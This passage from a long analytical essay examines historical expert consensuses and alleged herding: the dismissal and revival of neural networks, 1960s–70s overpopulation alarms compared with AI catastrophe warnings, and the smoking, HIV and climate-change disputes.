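Neural networks came back in the 1980s because researchers had found a way to train several layers. The method, backpropagation, works backward from an error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. It often works well in practice, though it lacks the guarantee of Rosenblatt's training rule, which always succeeds on tasks that a single layer can perform.

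The revival lasted about a decade. Then many researchers turned to support vector machines, which sort examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. They had a tidier mathematical theory, and a computer could reliably find the best boundary, whereas training a neural network might produce mediocre weights.

The best evidence of gatekeeping with a clear date comes from a 2003 paper by three Microsoft researchers, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. They recalled that in 2000 the organizers of a leading conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, had pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while papers that mentioned support vector machines were more likely to be.

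Reviewers may have been prejudiced against the term "neural network", but the papers that used it may also have been worse. After a decade of popularity, a method tends to attract routine work, while the best young researchers look for something newer. To separate these explanations, someone would have to show reviewers the same papers under different titles.

Results on handwritten digits give some idea of how the methods compared. Researchers trained their programs on 60,000 images and tested them on another 10,000. They often added distorted copies of the training images to give the programs more examples. Simard and colleagues used a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole image. They compared their results with earlier ones, including those LeCun, Bottou and colleagues reported in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998).

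| Method | Distortions in the training images | Test digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network of LeCun and colleagues | Simple ones, such as shifts and rotations | 0.7% |
| Best support vector machine | Simple | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network of Simard and colleagues | Simple | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network of Simard and colleagues | Elastic, imitating the wobble of a hand | 0.4% |

Simard and colleagues believed that 0.4% was the best result anyone had achieved. But when both methods used simple distortions, their network only tied with the best support vector machine, and they did not report a support vector machine's result with the elastic distortions. A reviewer who knew these figures had neither a good reason to reject neural networks nor a strong reason to prefer them.

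They thought the field had slowed because training a neural network seemed to require "arcane black magic". They suggested that some of the complicated techniques had been necessary only because computers used to be slow. Their hardware was about 30 times faster than what researchers had used eight years earlier, and they got better results from similar experiments.

Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks for reading digits, was still facing hostile reviewers in 2012. Early that year he submitted a paper reporting record results at labeling the parts of a scene to the main computer-vision conference, but withdrew it after reviewers gave it very low scores. He told an organizer that such reviewers were likely either ignorant of his methods or hostile to them. Another leading conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, accepted the work a few months later. LeCun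 made his complaint before the contest that vindicated his approach, so hindsight can't have shaped it, though authors often think badly of their reviewers.

The contest used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images. For each new image, a program had five guesses at the main object, chosen from 1,000 categories. In October 2012 a convolutional network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton missed the right answer 15.3% of the time. The runner-up, which used other methods, missed it 26.2% of the time. The organizers scored the entries against answers they had kept secret, so the winners did not have to persuade a reviewer that neural networks were worth trying. The next year, most of the leading entries were neural networks.

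### Whether doubt was a fair reading of the evidence

The winning network resembled the ones LeCun had been building since 1989. Its designers had made some improvements, but they also had far more labeled images, and graphics processors, developed for video games, that could do thousands of calculations at once. Training took five or six days on two of these processors. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Rawat and Wang, 2017) likewise attributes the revival of convolutional networks mainly to greater computing power and large amounts of labeled data.

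In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can succeed because it happens to suit the available hardware and software, and that neural networks were held back for decades because they did not. Standard processors executed instructions mostly one at a time, which suited symbolic AI much better. On her account, the skeptics were right that neural networks performed poorly but wrong to conclude that the idea was bad.

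Hardware only partly explains the first dismissal. Marshall Yovits, the Navy official who had funded Rosenblatt and defended him against his critics, told Olazaran that a large perceptron would have been "pointless" with the technology of the time. But researchers in the 1960s most needed a way to train several layers, and finding one was a mathematical problem. A computer of that period could have used backpropagation to train a small network to compute XOR. Paul Werbos described how to use the method for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but hardly anyone noticed for a decade.

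More money might have produced the breakthrough sooner by putting more people to work on it, though Denicoff warned that this was "too easy an answer". Two well-qualified groups had already tried and failed. Everyone in the field could see that, and it gave a funder in 1966 good reason for doubt. But it did not justify the later belief that multilayer networks had been proved useless. Few people who repeated that claim can have checked it, because Minsky and Papert had plainly labeled their view of such networks a guess. Shared evidence therefore explains much of the initial loss of interest, while herding and gatekeeping better explain why interest stayed low for so long.

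The hardware explanation is stronger for the second dismissal. Opinion began to shift as computers got faster and data more plentiful, before any single dramatic result, as we would expect if hardware and data had been the main obstacle. Hinton, LeCun and a few others had kept working on neural networks, supported from 2004 by a Canadian research institute, and attracted more followers as their results improved. A machine-learning blogger observed in *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011) that the International Conference on Machine Learning had held four sessions on neural networks that year, and that researchers were again using the "once disreputable" word "neural".

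If reviewers objected to the word itself, slow computers can't explain why, but the evidence that they did is mostly one correlation and authors' complaints. LeCun and Hinton both had research jobs and kept publishing during the second dismissal. Gatekeepers probably slowed the work and discouraged students from joining it. They could hardly have delayed a result like the one in 2012 by much, because ImageNet had been available only since 2009.

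## Overpopulation forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s: alarm that outran expert agreement

In the late 1960s the world's population was growing faster than ever before, and several popular books warned that it would soon outgrow its food supply. The most alarming forecasts proved wrong, and some critics of AI safety now cite them as a precedent. But it isn't clear that experts ever agreed on these forecasts, which came mainly from people who weren't demographers. Many demographers were skeptical.

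### What the forecasters claimed

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They predicted that by 1975 poor countries would need more food than America could spare. They proposed that America choose which countries to save, as army doctors choose among the wounded, and that it give up on India and Egypt.

In 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who specialized in butterflies, published *The Population Bomb*. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he and his wife Anne drafted it from his lecture notes in about three weeks. The book opened with the claim that the battle to feed humanity was over, that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Later printings extended the forecast of starvation into the 1980s. In a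 1971 speech quoted in *Population decline*, Ehrlich predicted that by 2000 Britain would be "a small group of impoverished islands" with some 70 million hungry people.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made conditional forecasts using a computer model of population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. Donella Meadows and colleagues at MIT built the model and wrote the report for the Club of Rome, a private group concerned with global problems. They found that the world would reach its limits within a hundred years if existing trends continued. When they doubled the non-renewable resources in the model, pollution caused a collapse instead.

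The scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* were conditional, and in the main one the collapse came in the 21st century, so nothing that happened by 1985 could refute it. In 2021 the researcher Gaya Herrington found that the world had roughly followed two of the scenarios. Only one of the two ends in outright collapse, but they hardly differ until about 2020, so the match so far is little evidence of which is right.

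### Whether experts agreed

Ehrlich's view that population growth was ruining the environment was more popular among natural scientists than among demographers. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* (Merchant and Grace, 2024) traces demographers' criticism of this view to a dinner session at the 1949 meeting of their American association. In his 1968 presidential address to the association, Ansley Coale argued that even half as many Americans could poison their air and water if nobody restricted their waste. A few demographers shared Ehrlich's view, including Kingsley Davis, one of the most eminent, who joined the board of the campaign group Zero Population Growth.

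*Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health*, by contrast, describes most demographers as accepting Thomas Malthus's 1798 idea that population tends to outgrow resources. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because many demographers had a milder worry, that rapid population growth would keep poor countries poor. Merchant and Grace say that demographers persuaded governments of this using a single simulation from the 1950s, in which Coale and the economist Edgar Hoover calculated that lower birth rates would leave Indians' average income about 40% higher after thirty years. Coale was therefore a main source of the milder claim, though he doubted Ehrlich's.

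The milder claim came much closer to being a consensus. Resources' *Is Population Still an Important Policy Issue?* recounts that many development specialists in the late 1960s concluded that rapid population growth made it very hard to raise incomes. In 1971 a National Academy of Sciences committee endorsed efforts to slow population growth. Fifteen years later, another committee from the academy's research council was much more cautious. It still thought slower population growth would help most developing countries, but only modestly, and it judged shortages of minerals and fuels to be at most a minor constraint on economic growth. By then researchers had found no automatic link between population growth and poverty, since a country's institutions and policies made a large difference.

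Dissenters had published their arguments well before this. In 1965 the Danish economist Ester Boserup argued that growing populations push farmers to use land more intensively, so that food output responds to the number of people. Donald Bogue, a demographer at the University of Chicago, predicted in 1967 that population growth would fall to about zero by 2000. His forecast was also wrong, as growth was still around 1.3% a year. The economist Julian Simon at first supported population control, but changed his mind after reading comparisons showing that countries with fast-growing populations had not generally had slower growth in income per person.

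Governments were also divided. Resources says that programs to reduce births spread around the world "to nearly universal approval". But at United Nations conferences in 1972 and 1974, leaders of poor countries rejected the idea that their growing populations were to blame for environmental damage or poverty.

Experts never reached a consensus that mass famine would come within a decade or two. They did largely agree for a time, on too little evidence, that rapid population growth held back poor countries. They weakened that claim as evidence accumulated, but took more than a decade to do so.

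### How repetition can spread an alarm

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how public alarm can outgrow the evidence. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When a vivid event gets people talking about a danger, examples become easier to recall, so more people believe in the danger and repeat the warning. Those with doubts keep quiet, so others hear fewer reasons for doubt.

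Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade, which combines an information cascade with reputational herding. Their main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a chemical dump. After the story broke in 1978, people who questioned the need to move the residents risked looking cold-hearted, and those who wanted more research seemed to be helping polluters. Activists, journalists and politicians can start such a cascade deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein note that these campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, but that the same process can suppress concern about serious dangers.

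People differ in how much social pressure it takes to make them join in, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that small differences can decide the outcome. Suppose one person in a group of 100 will denounce a danger unprompted, a second will join once one person has spoken, a third once two have, and so on. All 100 end up denouncing it. If the second person instead needs to hear two others first, nobody follows the first speaker, and the group looks indifferent. The two groups are almost identical in private, so an outsider can learn little about their members' real opinions from how many speak up.

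Paul Ehrlich's warnings about overpopulation reached the public repeatedly. He published an article in *New Scientist* in 1967, and the *Washington Post* reprinted it on March 10, 1968. A senator praised it the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026). On February 9, 1970, Johnny Carson gave Ehrlich a full hour of *The Tonight Show*, according to Vox's *The man who bet against humanity — and lost*. James Pethokoukis, in Faster, Please!'s *America's worst public intellectual, RIP*, counts some 20 appearances on the program between 1968 and 1981. Because all these warnings came from one man, a viewer who grew more convinced each time was counting the same opinion more than once.

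The alarm also reached professionals with no special knowledge of population. Briggs (1971), a hospital pathologist, published *The Population Explosion* in a Bristol medical journal. He argued that Brazil would have to double its schools, hospitals and houses within 25 years just to keep its poor in their present misery, and that this was "not technologically possible". Brazil's population grew by about two-thirds over that period, and Brazilians became richer and lived longer.

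There is less evidence that doubters stayed silent for fear of seeming callous. Merchant and Grace do report that demographers criticized the environmental alarm among themselves but rarely in public, because it won popular support for their own plans to reduce births. These demographers censored themselves to protect a cause they believed in rather than to avoid disapproval. Many other critics were "savaging" Ehrlich by the early 1970s, according to a historian's essay, Brewminate's *A Long Fuse*. Ehrlich did make disagreement unpleasant. Bauch's *The Bomb That Never Went Off* describes him comparing Simon to a flat-earther. But in 1980 *Science*, a leading journal, published Simon's attack on what he called an oversupply of false bad news.

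Some of the alarm needs no social explanation. World population growth peaked at over 2.1% a year in 1968, fast enough to double the population in 33 years. India's harvests failed in 1965 and 1966, and the country depended on huge shipments of American wheat. Someone who knew only these facts could reasonably have feared famine, though not with Ehrlich's certainty.

### What happened to food, births and deaths

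The table compares the late 1960s with recent years. The population figures are rounded United Nations estimates, and the food figures come from *Breeding and Domesticating Crops Adapted to Drought and Salinity*.

| Measure | Then | Later |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.5 billion (1968) | 8.2 billion (2024) |
| Annual population growth | 2.1% (1968) | 0.9% (2024) |
| Births per woman | About 5 (late 1960s) | 2.2 (2024) |
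| Deaths per 1,000 people each year | About 13 (late 1960s) | About 8 (2024) |
| Food supply per person per day | 2,200 calories (1960) | Over 2,800 calories (2009) |

The worst famines of the 1970s and 1980s, in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, are estimated to have killed a few million people in total, compared with the hundreds of millions that Ehrlich predicted. War and government policy played a large part in these famines. Government policy had also caused the century's deadliest famine, in China between 1959 and 1961, when tens of millions died after the government forced farmers into communes and seized their grain.

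The United Nations estimated that about 670 million people, one in twelve, were undernourished in 2024, and Africa's food supply per person remains well below the world average. Still, David Lam, an economist who led the demographers' association in 2011, judged that the world "did remarkably well in producing enough food and reducing poverty", according to Scientist Live's *The population bomb*. In his ten-year update, *Has the world survived the population bomb?* (2023), he found that food production was still growing faster than population.

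Ehrlich was wrong mainly about food. The population did double, though it took 43 years instead of 33. Farmers kept up by planting new varieties of wheat and rice that yielded far more grain when given fertilizer and water. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Norman Borlaug, the American agronomist who bred the wheat, had started work in Mexico in 1944. He too worried about population, and when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said the new crops could feed the world for about three decades but people also had to curb their numbers.

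The warnings may have helped prevent the disaster by encouraging family planning programs, which probably sped up a fall in population growth that had other causes. Resources gives the programs some of the credit, along with economic and social progress. Evidence from Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, supports this. Health workers began visiting women in some villages in 1977 to offer contraceptives, and by the mid-1990s fertility there was about 15% lower than in similar villages nearby. But the economist Lant Pritchett found in 1994 that differences in how many children women wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in fertility between countries.

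Ehrlich himself can't use this defense, because he said that crash programs would come too late. Population Connection's *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death* suggests that the mass deaths he predicted may yet occur. That is possible, but it would not make his forecast correct, because he gave dates.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted, and chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and receive it if they cost less. The world added more than 800 million people during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07, because the metals had lost almost 58% of their value.

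The result of the bet depended heavily on the starting year, though people often cite it as proof that Simon was right about population. RealClearMarkets' *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature, He Was Wicked* (2026) concedes that Ehrlich would have done better in the 1970s. The historian Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that economists simulated the wager for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 63% of the time. Yet people became much richer over that century, and no important metal ran out. A ten-year change in metal prices is therefore a poor test of whether population growth makes people poorer, and it doesn't test predictions of famine.

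### Coercive sterilization in India

Ehrlich argued that his advice would do no harm even if he was wrong, because people would still end up better fed, better housed and happier. Hegsted also saw no risk in telling Americans to eat less fat. But some of the measures Ehrlich supported were brutal. When an Indian minister proposed sterilizing all men with three or more children, Ehrlich thought America should have pressed India to do it and sent helicopters and surgical instruments.

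In 1974 Karan Singh, India's health minister, told the United Nations population conference that development was the best contraceptive. The next year Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency and suspended civil liberties, and in 1976 Singh announced a policy that let states make sterilization compulsory. According to Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, the government sterilized more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977 and sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation. Gandhi lost the March 1977 election, partly because of anger over the sterilization campaign.

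India's family planning program dated from 1952, so Ehrlich did not start it. Foreign pressure accelerated it, but some of that pressure came before his book. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson sent India wheat on condition that it speed up family planning.

Breakthrough Journal's *The Cruelty Is the Point* also blames Ehrlich for inspiring China's one-child policy. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces that policy to Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist. On a trip abroad in 1978, Song learned of European work in the tradition of *The Limits to Growth*. He used similar mathematics to project China's population and argued for a limit of one child per couple. If she is right, a cautious set of computer scenarios influenced the policy more than Ehrlich's loud predictions did.

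### The comparison with AI catastrophe

Several writers have cited the overpopulation scare to argue against fears that AI could kill everyone. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* lists the population bomb among supposedly imminent catastrophes that never came. The fullest comparison is Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), which likens Ehrlich to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. Yudkowsky thinks that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people, everyone on Earth will most likely die.

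The strongest form of the argument is that Ehrlich and Yudkowsky each extrapolated a real trend far beyond the evidence and announced the result with near certainty. On this view, they won their audiences by force of personality, and intelligent people who could not check the claims took them seriously. Both then demanded drastic remedies. Yudkowsky wants governments to track all sales of the processors used for AI and to be willing to bomb data centers that break the rules. If he is wrong, people may die for lack of medicines that AI could have helped discover. Neither man, the argument goes, would admit that events had refuted him. In 2023 Ehrlich still said he had made "no basic" mistakes, and Pessimists Archive expects Yudkowsky to do the same.

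Scott Alexander (2024) replied to arguments of this type on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that one failed warning shows only that warnings can fail, which everybody already knew, and that people have also worried too little, as they did about tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin. To infer from past false alarms that AI is safe, one would have to show that people worry needlessly more often than they ignore real dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this or could. Even a fair sample of past alarms would be weak evidence compared with direct evidence about the danger in question. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake when it argues for taking superintelligent AI seriously by citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy shortly before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

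His reply is effective against a bare list of failed prophecies, but less effective against Pessimists Archive, which points to specific resemblances. Those resemblances would matter if they helped explain why Ehrlich was wrong, or if they were more common in false alarms than in true ones.

The population trend that Ehrlich extrapolated roughly held, but he wrongly assumed that people would not adapt to it. When food becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives farmers a reason to grow more, and governments can see shortages coming. A skeptic about AI can fairly ask what people would do as the danger grew. Yudkowsky answers that they might get no second chance, because an AI able to defeat humanity would do so the first time it tried. Pessimists Archive rejects his comparison with chess, in which computers easily beat people, arguing that the real world is not a game with fixed rules that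 a machine can practice millions of times. Ehrlich's record can't settle that dispute about AI.

The comparison with Ehrlich fits Yudkowsky better than it fits concern about AI as a whole. Ehrlich studied butterflies, and many demographers thought he was wrong, whereas the alarm about AI has support among specialists. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and in surveys many AI researchers give that outcome some chance. They may be mistaken, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society.

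A danger can be real even if the remedies proposed for it are drastic. India's experience is a good reason to demand strong evidence before coercing people, and to count the harm a precaution would do if the forecast were wrong. This applies to bombing data centers, which could start a war, but much less to a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which Pessimists Archive also condemns.

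Ehrlich said that mass starvation would come whatever anyone did, whereas Yudkowsky's forecast of catastrophe is conditional on people building superhuman AI with roughly their present understanding. People could therefore avert the disaster by effort, as they may have helped to avert famine. But the condition also makes his claim harder to test, because if no catastrophe occurs, he can say that nobody has built such an AI yet or that precautions worked.

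Critics sometimes blur this difference. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman*, an Issues & Insights editorial from September 2026, put a warning by Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, alongside one of Ehrlich's. Ehrlich had said in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year "will be starving to death" over the next decade. Coxon said that AI "can kill us all by the end of the decade". Ehrlich's claim was plainly false by 1980. If people are still alive in 2030, that will count against anyone who thought extinction by then was very likely, but it won't show that Coxon was wrong to call it possible.

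## Consensuses accused of herding that held up

The mistaken consensuses on Iraq, dietary fat, the economy and neural networks may share features that are just as common when experts are right. To find out, we need cases where critics alleged herding but the consensus held up. Three of the best known are smoking, HIV and climate change.

| Claim | Who alleged herding | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes cause lung cancer | Ronald Fisher, a British statistician, from 1957 | Medical officials had closed the question too early, and their many studies shared one weakness |
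| HIV causes AIDS | Peter Duesberg, an American molecular biologist, from 1987 | The government endorsed the theory before scientists had debated it, and dissenters lost funding |
| People have caused most of the recent global warming | Edward Wegman, an American statistician, in 2006 | Researchers who studied past climates wrote papers together, reviewed one another's work and reused the same data |

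### Fisher's case against the smoking studies

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States reported that lung cancer patients were more likely to smoke than other patients. One of them, Richard Doll, had first suspected the tar on new roads. By 1958 nineteen studies from around the world had reached the same result, and the *British Medical Journal* had called for a campaign to warn the public.

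Fisher, who had founded much of modern statistics, including the theory of randomized experiments, dismissed the nineteen studies in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958) as "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". He objected that they had all compared people who chose to smoke with people who chose not to, though he didn't claim that the investigators had copied one another. If the two groups differed in some hidden way that affected cancer, every study would contain the same error, and the nineteenth would add little to the first. He accepted that nobody could run the decisive experiment, which would force randomly chosen teenagers to smoke, but he thought that investigators should then have worked harder to exclude other explanations.

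Fisher proposed two other explanations for the link between smoking and lung cancer. The early stages of cancer might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke, or some genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Fisher (1959), in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, supported the second idea with data on German twins. Smoking habits differed distinctly in 24% of identical pairs and 51% of non-identical pairs, which suggested that genes influence smoking. A writer in *New Scientist* objected that identical twins might simply imitate each other more. Fisher answered with British data on identical twins separated at or soon after birth. Only four of these 27 pairs had different habits, compared with five of 26 pairs who grew up together.

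Fisher also found an awkward result in the first study by Doll and his colleague Austin Bradford Hill. Lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than other patients to say that they inhaled. Doll and Hill suspected that patients had misunderstood the question, but then left it out of their survey of 40,000 doctors, who would have understood it. Fisher rightly complained about this. Cuyler Hammond later found, in a much larger American study, that smokers who inhaled more deeply had a higher risk.

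Fisher smoked a pipe, and tobacco manufacturers paid him as a consultant. As with the nutritionists who advised food companies, this was a good reason to check his argument but didn't refute it.

### Cornfield's reply

In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered, one by one, critics' objections to the view that smoking causes lung cancer. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, describes their answer to Joseph Berkson, another statistician, who thought the studies might have started with unusually healthy non-smokers. If so, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have narrowed over time, but it widened.

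A hidden gene was harder to exclude because nobody had identified one. Cornfield asked how common it would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless and a gene accounts for the whole difference in lung cancer. Let *s* be the share of smokers who carry the gene and *n* the smaller share of non-smokers who do. If carriers have a risk of *a* and everyone else has a lower risk of *b*, smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is

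(*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*) / (*na* + (1 − *n*)*b*).

The gene makes the biggest difference when people without it never get lung cancer, so that *b* is zero. The ratio is then *s*/*n*, its maximum. So if smokers have nine times the risk of nonsmokers, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

| Smokers with the gene | Non-smokers with the gene | Effect of the gene | Smokers' risk relative to non-smokers' |
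|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | Ten times the risk | 2.3 |
| 60% | 20% | Only carriers get lung cancer | 3 |
| 90% | 10% | Ten times the risk | 4.8 |
| 90% | 10% | Only carriers get lung cancer | 9 |

At most one non-smoker in nine could carry such a gene, since otherwise more than 100% of smokers would have to carry it. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, so a gene that explained their cancers could occur in at most one non-smoker in 60. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes Cornfield and his colleagues as writing that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

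According to *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023), Cornfield had proved only half of the argument. Schlesselman proved the other half in 1978, showing that the gene must also multiply its carriers' risk by at least nine. Both conditions are necessary, but even together they aren't sufficient. In Hammond and Daniel Horn's 1958 study, 397 of 78,954 smokers and 51 of 108,829 non-smokers developed lung cancer, a risk ratio of 10.73. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) shows that a gene that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk by 10.73 could account for a ratio of at most 5.63. Smoking would still nearly double the risk. Both numbers would have to be about 21 to explain the whole difference, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calculates from the same data.

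Geneticists have since found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer, so Fisher was right that such genes exist. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, report that among people who smoke equally heavily, those with two copies of one variant have 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of those with none. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, the variant would raise smokers' risk to only about 1.7 times that of non-smokers.

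Cornfield's argument is weaker when a powerful hidden cause is plausible. In Zhang and Small's example, the chemist Linus Pauling reported in 1976 that terminal cancer patients lived about 210 days with vitamin C and about 50 without it. But he had not accounted for how advanced each patient's cancer was, and doctors had apparently declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier in the disease. Randomized trials later found no benefit.

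Identical twins provided a more direct test of Fisher's theory. If genes fully explained the link between smoking and lung cancer, a smoker should have the same risk of the disease as an identical twin who had never smoked. Early twin studies found only small differences in mortality, according to *Cigarette Smoking As a Cause of Lung Cancer and Coronary Heart Disease* (2014). In a later, larger set of identical pairs, the twin who had smoked was about five times as likely to get lung cancer.

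Fisher also objected that women had taken up smoking much faster than men over the previous fifty years, yet lung cancer was rising faster in men. The causal theory could explain this only if the disease took decades to develop, in which case women's rates would have to rise later. Women's rates did rise, and by the late 1980s lung cancer was killing more American women than breast cancer was.

### HIV and the charge of enforced orthodoxy

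In April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, told a press conference that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. Their papers came out the following month. Duesberg was a Berkeley expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In 1987 he argued in the journal *Cancer Research* that HIV was harmless. He later blamed AIDS in America mainly on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first drug prescribed against the virus.

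Duesberg said that the government had made the theory that HIV causes AIDS official before anyone could debate it, and that scientists' funding then depended on accepting it. He lost a large federal research grant himself. Some of his scientific objections were reasonable in 1987, when nobody could explain how a virus that seemed to infect so few immune cells could destroy the immune system. In 1995 two teams found that HIV produces billions of new particles a day, while the body struggles to replace the cells that die.

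By then other researchers had tested his explanation directly. In Vancouver, Martin Schechter and colleagues followed 715 gay men for about eight years. All 136 who developed AIDS were among the 365 who had HIV, although many of the uninfected men used the same drugs. Sarah Darby and colleagues examined deaths among British men with severe hemophilia, who injected clotting factor made from donated blood, some of which had contained HIV. Before the epidemic, about 8 per 1,000 of these men died each year. The rate stayed the same among uninfected men but reached 81 per 1,000 among infected men in 1991 and 1992.

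The two theories implied opposite results from treatment. From 1996 American doctors widely prescribed drug combinations that included protease inhibitors, designed to block an enzyme that HIV needs to reproduce. If such drugs caused AIDS, deaths should have risen. Instead, the American death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997. Duesberg was partly right about AZT. It was toxic at the high doses doctors first used, and a trial published in 1994 found no lasting benefit from taking it early on its own.

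Patients who get new drugs may differ from those who don't, so even a fall this large could in principle be misleading. The START trial, published in 2015, met Fisher's standard. Researchers randomly assigned 4,685 people with HIV, whose immune systems were still healthy, to begin treatment immediately or to wait. Over about three years, 42 people in the immediate-treatment group died or became seriously ill, compared with 96 in the group that waited.

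South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took the dissenters seriously. In 2000 he appointed Duesberg and several others to an advisory panel on AIDS, and his government delayed providing drugs in public hospitals. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. They based their estimate of what South Africa could have done partly on what its neighbors did. By 2005 it was treating about 23% of the people who needed the drugs, while Botswana was treating 85% and Namibia 71%. The economist Nicoli Nattrass compared the country with its Western Cape province, which had defied the national policy, and estimated the toll at 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007.

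Both estimates depend on how quickly a larger and less well-organized health system could have expanded treatment. The drugs were also expensive at first, so Duesberg's theory was not the only reason for the delay. But the estimates are similar despite using different benchmarks, and most of the deaths would remain even if both estimates were far too high.

### Climate change and the "hockey stick"

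Wegman's charge concerned only one part of climate science. In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes estimated the Northern Hemisphere's temperature over the past thousand years from tree rings and other natural records. Their graph is nearly flat until it rises steeply in the 20th century, so people called it the hockey stick. Two Canadian critics, Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, showed that a step in the statistical method tended to produce this shape. Joe Barton, a Republican congressman, then asked Wegman to investigate.

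In a July 2006 report, Wegman and two other statisticians agreed with the criticism of the method. They also mapped who had written papers with whom and found that at least 43 researchers had co-authored papers with Mann. They concluded that "'independent studies' may not be as independent as they might appear" (quoted in Salon, 2006). Crooked Timber's *Adventures in social network analysis* (2006) called the co-authorship analysis the report's only new contribution.

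A map that starts with one man's co-authors will always put him in the middle. It shows that the researchers knew one another, but not that any of them approved a paper they should have rejected. When members of Congress asked Wegman how he had shown that reviewers were sympathetic, he answered that sympathetic reviewers are most likely in a small, specialized field. That is a reason to look for evidence of lenient reviews, but he had not supplied any. He and his colleagues later published the analysis in a statistics journal, which accepted it six days after submission, according to SourceWatch's *Wegman Report*. The journal retracted the article in 2011 because parts of it were plagiarized.

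Wegman's complaint about the data was stronger. Climate Audit's *Wegman report released* (2006) includes his observation that many studies had reused the same tree rings and other records. Ten studies can agree because they all use the same misleading tree rings, just as nineteen studies of smokers could agree because of a hidden gene.

A National Research Council committee had reviewed the same work a month earlier. It had high confidence that recent decades were the warmest in 400 years but less confidence about the period from 900 to 1600, according to the National Academies' *'High Confidence' That Planet Is Warmest in 400 Years* (2006). The committee advised against Mann's statistical method but found that it had little effect on the result, because researchers who avoided it got similar curves. Wegman had not redone the calculation to see whether the error mattered. Mann, Zhang and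 colleagues later repeated the work with far more records in *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations*. They again found that recent warmth was probably unusual, this time with or without tree rings.

The committee noted that reconstructions of past temperatures are not the main evidence that people are warming the planet, so most of that evidence would have remained even if the hockey stick had been wrong. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, the layer above it. A brighter sun would tend to warm both. Satellites and weather balloons have since recorded that the lower atmosphere is warming while the stratosphere cools.

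### Critics who checked the temperature record

Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, had criticized the hockey stick and also doubted the thermometer records. He suspected that growing cities had warmed the weather stations near them, that many stations were poor, and that researchers had chosen their data selectively. In 2010 he founded the Berkeley Earth project to repeat the analysis. Some of the money came from a foundation run by Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who has funded opponents of climate policy.

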